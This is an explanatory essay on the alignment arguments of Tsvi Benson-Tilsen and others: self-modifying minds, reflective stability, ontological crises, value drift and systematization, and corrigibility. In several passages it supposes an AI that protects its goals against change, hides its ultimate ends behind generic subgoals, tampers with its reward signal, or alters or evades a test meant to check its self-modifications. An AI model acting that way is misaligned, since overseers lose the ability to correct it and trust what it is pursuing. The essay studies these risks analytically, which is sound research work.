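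Running the check can itself have effects. Anthropic asked the Xena guide's author to look at 13 million lines of code that it had generated for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The author put the code in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, before trying to run it, because AI-generated code could in theory delete all of a user's files.

An operator could close some of these routes by discarding the proof and recording only that it passed. But people would then lose the proof's new ideas, which are the reason Benson-Tilsen gives for wanting such a mind. Most subjects also have no equivalent of Lean. For example, whether a nanomachine design is safe depends on what the machine does once built, and nobody can write out the relevant facts about the world as axioms.

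### How self-modification undermines the guarantees

In each of the favourable cases, something such as Bayes' rule or the agent's goal stays fixed while everything else varies. Benson-Tilsen expects an observer to find little that stays fixed in a mind that modifies itself.

He considers a mind that will do one thing if it believes a proposition P and another if it believes the opposite. An observer who doesn't know which the mind will believe can at least expect its probabilities for P and not-P to add up to about one, so that whatever it does will suit some consistent set of beliefs. Even this very modest conclusion depends on the mind continuing to think in terms of P, keeping its probabilities consistent and acting on them.

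Benson-Tilsen calls regularities like this one "polygenic", a word geneticists use for traits that many genes influence. Many elements help determine whether the regularity's conditions hold, and the mind might revise any of them. He thinks the mind would have a particular incentive to revise whatever carries its goals into action, because a change there affects everything it does.

Suppose, for illustration, that a guarantee needs 100 elements to stay unchanged, and that each has an independent 99% chance of doing so through a period of growth. The chance that all of them stay unchanged is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. After a second such period, it is about 13%.

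The calculation assumes that the guarantee needs every one of its elements, but polygenic traits often don't work that way. Height depends on so many genes that a change in one usually makes little difference. Engineers give aircraft duplicate systems so that the loss of one does little harm. To show that a regularity is fragile, Benson-Tilsen has to show both that many elements affect it and that losing a few would break it. He does show this for one important case, the parts that carry goals into action, where a single change could redirect the whole mind.

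He also argues that the observer's ignorance compounds. When a mind changes itself by means the observer doesn't understand, nothing the observer knows necessarily applies to the result. If the result then helps create further elements, the observer is ignorant of those too. Benson-Tilsen anticipates the objection that he is counting the same ignorance twice. He answers that when one poorly understood element creates another, the observer learns that the first was stranger than it seemed and also faces a second strange element.

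He says only that this happens "by default", and the example of Lean suggests how people might avoid it. A mathematician can rely on a checked proof from a source that nobody understands, because every proof has to pass the same test. Similarly, a mind's changes to itself could be required to pass a fixed test before they took effect, so the observer would need to understand only the test. The test would be difficult to write, because somebody would have to state the property that the changes must preserve in terms that still applied to unfamiliar designs. The mind would also have to be unable to alter the test or get around it.

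### The argument from reflective stability

Reflective stability is the property of surviving a mind's own efforts to change itself. In June 2024, on *TsviBT's Shortform*, a page of brief posts on the Alignment Forum, Benson-Tilsen complained that the field had never understood why it matters. People thought that it had to do with getting guarantees, or with ideal rationality. He considered the basic argument simpler than that:

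1. A highly capable mind has a source of knowledge.
2. That source involves deep change.
3. A lot of deep change means that many strong pursuits of goals are acting on everything in the mind.
4. Under those conditions nothing lasts unless it has to, whether it is a constraint, a data format or a whole scheme of concepts.
5. Anyone who wants a property to last, such as the property that the machine doesn't kill all humans, must therefore know what sort of thing can last and in what surroundings.
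6. Any lasting element that helps to determine the mind's goals must do so in a way that actively makes it last.

Businesses provide a rough parallel for the fourth step. Managers who need to cut costs will eventually drop an inspection that slows production, even if none of them opposes safety, unless the law requires it or someone with authority insists on it. But many things last despite strong pressure to change. Most people who type in English still use the QWERTY keyboard layout, despite decades of interest in faster ones, because switching seems more trouble than it's worth. The fourth step is false as a general rule unless this kind of inertia counts as a reason why something "has to" last, and if it does count, the step is compatible with a great many properties lasting.

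One reply to the post said that the second and third steps are unclear. The post doesn't explain what makes a change deep, or why a source of knowledge should involve such changes. Learning to think statistically changes a person more than learning the capital of Mongolia does, and Benson-Tilsen presumably means something like the first, since it resembles what he elsewhere calls diasystemic novelty. He also doesn't explain where the strong pursuits of goals come from. He may mean that a mind working on a hard problem sets itself many smaller goals, such as remembering more or reasoning faster, and reshapes whatever gets in their way. If so, the third step depends on his earlier claim that agency comes with novelty, and is no more certain than that claim.

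Another reply was that a capable mind has little reason to rebuild itself repeatedly. This has some merit, because once a mind works well, further rebuilding has less to offer and might do damage. A mind with a settled goal would also have a reason to protect it, since a later version with a different goal would stop pursuing the original one. The main essay itself remarks that agency "might point the way to reflective stability". But such a mind would protect a bad goal as firmly as a good one, and the reply does not cover the period before its goals settle. People also change deeply without setting out to rebuild themselves, as students do when they learn to think like physicists.

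Seth Herd, an alignment researcher, replied that humans could stay in charge of the mind's updates. This is the most practical of the objections, because it would stop the mind's own goals from acting on everything in it. People would still have to judge what an unfamiliar update would do. They could compare the mind's behaviour before and after each update and reject any that made it worse, but they would miss effects that appeared only in situations they had not tried. They would also need to control everything that works like an update, including notes the mind keeps for its own later use. All of this is easier if updates are small and infrequent, so Herd's proposal would work best for a mind that grows slowly.

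Benson-Tilsen mentions earlier research, led by Yudkowsky, on how an agent could approve its own successors. This research includes the study of "tiling", where each version of an agent builds a next version that it has reason to trust. It ran into a limit from logic. Suppose an agent reasons in a formal system T and wants to build a successor that takes an action only when T proves the action safe. To trust the successor in general, the agent would like to prove in T that whatever T proves safe is safe. Löb's theorem rules this out for most purposes. It states that if T proves "if T proves S, then S is true", then T already proves S. The agent can therefore vouch for the successor's conclusions only by proving each of them itself, which defeats the purpose of building a successor that can go further. It could approve a successor that reasons in a weaker system, but a growing mind can't become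 weaker with every version. Benson-Tilsen thinks the basic problem remains after the failure of this work, and that researchers can't respond just by trying something else.

His 2024 post allowed for exceptions, and in a 2026 discussion he gave one from his own life. He favours changing himself radically in the long run, but he thinks he can permanently decide never to torture a person pointlessly. He granted that someone else could tamper with his head and remove the commitment, but said that if he were left to improve himself, he would never change his mind about it. He also suggested that stable elements come about in different ways. Minds in general may converge on something like Bayesian reasoning, whereas a commitment like his lasts because a particular mind chooses what to be.

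The concession is consistent with his argument that most things don't last, but it makes the outlook less bleak than the fourth step suggests. How much less is hard to judge from one person's confidence about himself, since nobody has put such a commitment through unlimited self-improvement. He also knows about his commitment from the inside, whereas people who built a machine would have to establish from the outside that it had one. If they could, they would understand one valuable thing about the machine without knowing what else it wanted. They would still depend on the machine to recognise a person, and to recognise torture as pointless, after its ideas about both had changed.

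## Specifying goals for a mind whose concepts change

Anyone who gives a mind a goal has to state it in concepts, and a growing mind keeps revising its concepts. In the last part of the main essay, Benson-Tilsen writes that there may be "no clean separation of values from understanding", especially before the mind has settled on the kind of world it wants. If so, whatever makes the mind's understanding hard to follow does the same to its values. Those values would shift as the mind grew, and might take forms that neither people nor the mind itself could put into words.

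He adds that a mind can easily hide its ultimate ends behind subgoals that would serve almost any end. Someone who saves money, for example, might want a house, early retirement or a run for office, and the saving looks the same until they start to spend. An observer might not even be able to tell whether a mind has ends of its own or is working for people and willing to accept correction, since it would gather knowledge and resources in both cases. If the mind has to work with a lot of autonomy, people need to know its ends, and know that they will last, before it starts.

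### Drift or conflict

All this makes a mind's values hard to read. In October 2022, five months before he completed the main essay, Benson-Tilsen argued for the stronger claim that growth changes those values. An agent's values rank possible worlds, and it can rank only worlds that it can describe. Once it thinks with new concepts, it can describe different worlds, so its values have to change too. If it keeps the new understanding separate from the rest of its thinking, some other agency must use that understanding, and that agency is then in conflict with the original agent. A mind that gains a lot of understanding therefore has to accept a lot of value drift or a lot of conflict.

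The risk of conflict is familiar to anyone who relies on an expert. Company directors who don't understand their engineers' advice can't tell whether it serves the company or the engineers. They could redo some of the reasoning themselves, but Benson-Tilsen points out that such checks take a lot of work and may not cover every choice.

Still, an adviser with some agency may want the same things as the person it advises. The directors' ignorance is a reason to worry about conflict, but doesn't show that there is any. Benson-Tilsen doubted the argument for drift. He asked why an agent couldn't let its old values direct the new understanding, without forming an opinion on every possibility it had just noticed. He ended by guessing that absorbing new understanding is desirable, and that human values must somehow be compatible with it. Whether old values can direct new understanding depends on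 how well they translate into the new concepts.

### When a goal's terms stop applying

Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) considers an agent whose goal refers to things in its ontology, its model of what the world contains. If the agent replaces that model, the goal may no longer be well defined, and the agent must reinterpret it before it can plan. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis. In his example, an agent that knows classical physics wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and might not appear in its model at all.

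Programmers could avoid the crisis by telling the agent to maximise a reward signal, because the agent's possible inputs stay the same whatever it believes about the world. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory because people want changes in the world, the signal is only a proxy for those changes, and the agent might tamper with the signal.

He proposed translating the goal instead. Suppose U gives the value of each state in the old ontology. The agent looks for a map φ from new states to old ones, and values a new state s at U(φ(s)). If φ assigns probabilities to several old states, the agent averages their values, weighted by those probabilities. To choose φ, the agent also looks for a map from old states to new ones. It adjusts both maps until each ontology, translated through them, matches the other's predictions about the effects of actions and the agent's observations as closely as possible.

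De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions. The agent can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and it wants to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five positions. The best map from ten runs matched each end with the same end in the old model, the second position with the old second, and the fourth with the old third. The middle position was split almost evenly between the old second and third. Under this map, the agent still goes to the right end, as most people would expect.

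This was an easy case, because the agent can see the right end whichever ontology it uses. If it had wanted to stand in the third of the four positions, the same map would give the new fourth position a value of 1 and the middle one about 0.5. The agent would then value the middle position about as much as a coin toss between the fourth position and the left end. Nothing in the original goal supports that valuation, which comes entirely from the translation method. De Blanc described his method as ad hoc and impractical for large ontologies.

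Defining the goal more precisely at the start helps only partly. *Ontology identification problem*, a page on the online reference work Arbital, discusses a machine whose goal is to make diamond. The programmers could define carbon by its six protons and protons by their quarks, and still be wrong about what quarks are made of. Even if they knew exactly what diamond was, they would still have to identify what represents it in the machine's model of the world.

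### An illustration

An agent's past choices may not determine the translation, as an invented example shows. An agent values A at 1 and B at 0. It then learns that A comes in two equally common kinds, A1 and A2, which it has never told apart. It could value both kinds at 1, or value A1 at 2 and A2 at 0. Either way, an A of unknown kind is worth 1 on average, so both valuations fit every choice the agent has made.

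| Option | A1 = 1, A2 = 1 | A1 = 2, A2 = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| An unspecified A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 |
| A 50% chance of an unspecified A, otherwise B | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A2 for certain | 1 | 0 |

Given a choice between the last two options, the agent takes A2 if both kinds are worth 1, and the gamble if A2 is worth nothing. Any other pair of values that averages 1 would fit the past equally well.

When people have discovered that one concept covered two things, they have sometimes kept valuing both and sometimes only one. After mineralogists found in the nineteenth century that jade was two different minerals, people went on valuing both. A prospector who learns that half of the "gold" in a pan is pyrite keeps only the gold. People settle such cases by asking why they wanted the thing, but this agent has no reasons beyond its numbers. Its designers could give it reasons, but they would have to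 state them in concepts that might also change.

Now suppose the agent discovers an outcome C that its old terms classify as neither A nor B. Its past choices required the values of A1 and A2 to average 1, but they don't restrict the value of C.

### Acting only where the old terms are clear

Benson-Tilsen's doubt about value drift suggests a cautious rule under which such an agent follows its new understanding only when the consequences have an unambiguous meaning in the old terms. He compared this to using a "conservative" concept, one that a machine keeps close to the examples people have given it. The entry *conservative concept* on the discussion site LessWrong gives the example of burritos, where the hope is that a machine could learn from wholesome ones to avoid making poisonous ones, without anyone having to show it every poison.

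In the example, the rule could lead the agent to make a mistake even before C comes up. A2 is an A in the old terms, so the agent would take it even if it corresponds to the pyrite. The agent would also have to reject any plan that might lead to C. Suppose A is worth 1, one plan gives A with 99% probability and C with 1%, and the only alternative is the 50% chance of A. The first plan is better unless C is worth less than −49, since 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−49) = 0.5, but the agent would reject it even if C were better than A. A mind with many new concepts would find some chance of an unclassified outcome in nearly every plan, including doing nothing, so it would also need a rule for choosing when every option carries that chance.

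In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer describes a similar drawback. He imagines humans who do what ants want, as defined by the ants' own concepts. In one version, the humans may study anything but may take only actions that ants can recognise. When a fungus strikes, they lead infected ants away from the others, but many colonies collapse because the humans may not use an antifungal, which is too far beyond anything ants could understand.

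Looser rules lead to other problems. In one version, humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters near a colony, so they start breeding anteaters. In another, humans may do anything except alter what is sacred to the ants, such as the ant hill. They fill other planets with laboratories working to protect the ants, but can't take the ants there because that would change the hill.

Conitzer also imagines a council that tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood as much as humans do. It concludes that some ants would like to travel at nearly the speed of light to watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that the council's question is meaningful, since ants that understood such a possibility would have to be different from actual ants. He argues that if the council instead decided to maximise the ants' pleasure minus their pain, it would be relying more on its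 own view of what is good for ants than on the ants' view.

People have an advantage over the ants, because a machine that discovered C could explain it to them and ask what they wanted. Conitzer considers whether people could understand enough to contribute to such decisions, but sees no reason to be confident that they could. He points out that a century of work has not produced a good intuitive understanding of quantum physics. Asking would also be slow, and the machine could influence the answer by how it described C. But where people can follow the explanation, asking them would greatly reduce what is lost by following the cautious rule.

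### Values that become simpler and broader

In *Value systematization*, Richard Ngo (2023) argues that a mind may itself learn to treat its existing values as special cases of simpler and broader ones, as physicists came to treat Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity. His clearest human example is the utilitarian, who begins with ordinary moral intuitions and ends up caring mainly about total welfare. The mind has to balance simplicity against preserving its existing values and goals, which Ngo calls conservatism.

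An agent that cared a lot about simplicity might notice that A1, A2 and C share some property that B lacks, and start to value that property. It would then have an answer for C, but one that depended on its preference for simplicity as well as its old values. Ngo thinks the results for AI could be good or bad. Obedience and human morality might merge into the goal of doing what people would have wanted in some idealised setting. But a machine that valued emotional connections with people might come to value influence over them. If he is right, value drift has a direction, though he expects that direction to be hard to predict.

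A commenter asked why a mind would do this. The commenter argued that if it values X, Y and Z for their own sake, it has no reason to start valuing W instead, however neatly W summarises them. Someone who wants a gear to turn once a minute will still want that after learning what the whole machine is for. Ngo replied that many values are not so well defined. He gave the example of people who, in the trolley problem, think it right to pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley, killing one person to save several, but wrong to push someone onto the tracks. These people may also say that using a lever is morally no different from using one's hands, in which case they have to revise something to be consistent.

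Ngo's reply explains why a mind would fill gaps in its values, but is less convincing about why a broad value would override a clear one. In his example of overriding, a person who strongly values honesty becomes a utilitarian and starts lying whenever it is useful, even though their old value already gave a clear answer in many of those cases. Ngo calls the whole account speculative. He expects early general AI systems to be more conservative than humans because they will have less need to simplify.

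### Looking for what sets the goal

Designers who want to control how a mind handles such cases need to know what to specify. In *Fundamental question* (2023), completed a month after the main essay, Benson-Tilsen asked what determines a mind's effects. Listing all its neurons or transistors would be a correct but useless answer, like handing someone a whole computer when they ask where in it the addition happens. Designers need a useful answer because they can't run the mind, look at all its effects, adjust it and run it again. They can't even test a list-sorting program on every list, because there are too many.

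Benson-Tilsen was looking for something that would determine the mind's final effects and that was small enough for people to handle, in terms they could learn to use. He accepted that some minds might contain no such thing. He also rejected the answer that the makers specify a mind's effects by building it. If they control every detail of the mind, it has no creativity and is nearly useless. If it finds new ideas on its own, the makers still have to explain what determines how it will use those ideas.

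Two months later, in *Telopheme, telophore, and telotect* (2023), he distinguished two parts of the problem. A telopheme is the part of a mind that specifies its goal, such as a utility function that scores possible worlds. A telophore is the smallest set of elements that makes the telopheme determine what the mind ultimately does. Without a telophore, he wrote, a telopheme is "just an inscription on a box labeled 'utility function'". The telotect is whatever builds both. If a human can modify a mind at will, the telophore includes the human, because nothing inside the mind alone explains how its goal survived the human's scrutiny. Even with an idealised agent, people would need to be able to translate their descriptions of worlds into the agent's own to choose its goal by writing a new utility function.

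Benson-Tilsen later doubted that the two parts can be separated. The agent that discovered A1 and A2, for example, needs some rule for deciding what each is worth. The rule seems to belong to the telopheme because it helps determine which outcomes the agent pursues, but the agent also uses it to interpret the stated goal, which is the telophore's role. In a note he added to the essay, he counted such rules as part of the telopheme, but conceded that if they draw on the whole mind, "the telopheme idea is just confused". He told a commenter that the concepts "don't really work", because liking a certain process should count as a value in its own right.

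### The parliament

Processes have a larger role in *Ah Motiva 2* (2025), where Benson-Tilsen observes that human values are spread throughout the mind. A friendship, for instance, consists partly of noticing the friend in the street more easily than one would notice an acquaintance, and partly of skills that work better in the friend's company. He allows that a more cleanly designed mind might keep its values separate, but argues that any value has to refer to things in the world, and so has to keep working as the mind learns more about them.

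Benson-Tilsen gives the example of people who value parliamentary government. They want a parliament to make decisions, including ones about matters nobody has thought of yet, which is different from wanting a particular budget or law. He calls this a process value. It offers a way to handle an ontological crisis, because a parliament that learned about A2 or C could debate what to do about it.

Benson-Tilsen argues that a process value can last only if the process can absorb new ways of thinking. Suppose a new technology is powerful enough to take control away from a parliament whose members don't understand it. The members might believe they were still handling every issue that came before them while others took over. If the technology were itself a way of thinking, the parliament couldn't simply suppress it, because the enforcers would have to understand it to recognise it. He concludes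 that stable process values must be "radically open".

This would be another problem for the cautious rule, since an agent that acts only on its old terms is closed in the same way as the failing parliament. However, the parliament loses power because people with other aims use the technology. A value inside a single mind faces the same threat only if new understanding serves existing rival values or introduces new ones. The prediction of conflict assumes that it does, but this is disputed. Real parliaments have also survived many technologies that few of their members understood, largely by consulting experts, though this gives the experts some of the power.

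Openness also makes it harder to specify what the process will produce. Benson-Tilsen notes that working out a parliament's preferences in advance might require simulating its proceedings. A parliament open to any new way of thinking might adopt one that justified abolishing elections. Designers would therefore need reasons both to trust the process and to think it would last.

Benson-Tilsen offers no such reason, but he does describe a kind of mind that would look to people for guidance. A corrigible mind, one that accepts correction, would regard its goals and plans as products of people's flawed attempt to build a helper. When a plan seemed good to it, it would suspect that its makers might have made a mistake in building it. Faced with A2, it would ask what they had been trying to achieve when they told it to value A. He does not explain how to build such a mind.

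### Whether designers need a theory of all minds

Cole Wyeth, a doctoral student in computer science at the University of Waterloo, has questioned how general a theory of minds needs to be. In *"We are confused about agency"* (2026), he argued that agency may be intricate rather than confusing, and that safety researchers should focus on specific confusions, such as what it means for one system to reliably let another correct it.

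In the discussion of that post, Wyeth objected to Benson-Tilsen's claim in *Fundamental question* that designing a mind with specifiable effects is "out of order" until people understand what determines the effects of minds in general. Wyeth argued that it is often easier to design something that works predictably than to check whether an arbitrary thing works. Programmers can write programs they can verify, even though they can't verify arbitrary programs. Benson-Tilsen's own example of the sorting program supports this, since a programmer can prove that a well-written one will sort any list without having to test it on every list, which nobody could do.

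Benson-Tilsen agreed that the claim Wyeth had read in the passage was wrong, and that designers may not need to understand all or most minds, but he largely stood by the passage in its context. He replied that people need to design only one mind that works, but can't do so without understanding minds somewhat more generally, and he didn't know how much more. Without that understanding, he thought, designers would struggle to tell which elements of a mind would last as it changed itself.

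Wyeth also doubted that the question of what determines a mind's effects has a clean general answer, and asked what determines the development of an embryo or an ecosystem. Benson-Tilsen considered these poor comparisons because a mind can aim itself, whereas an embryo is fairly easy to disrupt and won't correct itself. But embryos can recover from some severe disruptions. In 1891, the biologist Hans Driesch separated the first two cells of sea urchin embryos and found that each could develop into a complete, smaller larva. The embryo corrects its course without any part that represents a goal, so a mind that can aim itself may not have such a part either.

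Wyeth's objection means that designers can choose a mind that is unusually easy to predict, but they still have to write a specification before they can prove anything about it. Writing one for a sorting program is easy, because what counts as a sorted list doesn't change while the program runs. A specification for a mind that forms new concepts would have to cover outcomes like C, which the designers can't describe when they write it. They could require the mind to consult them about such outcomes, but they would then have to show that it would recognise one when it arose and keep consulting them after its concepts had changed.
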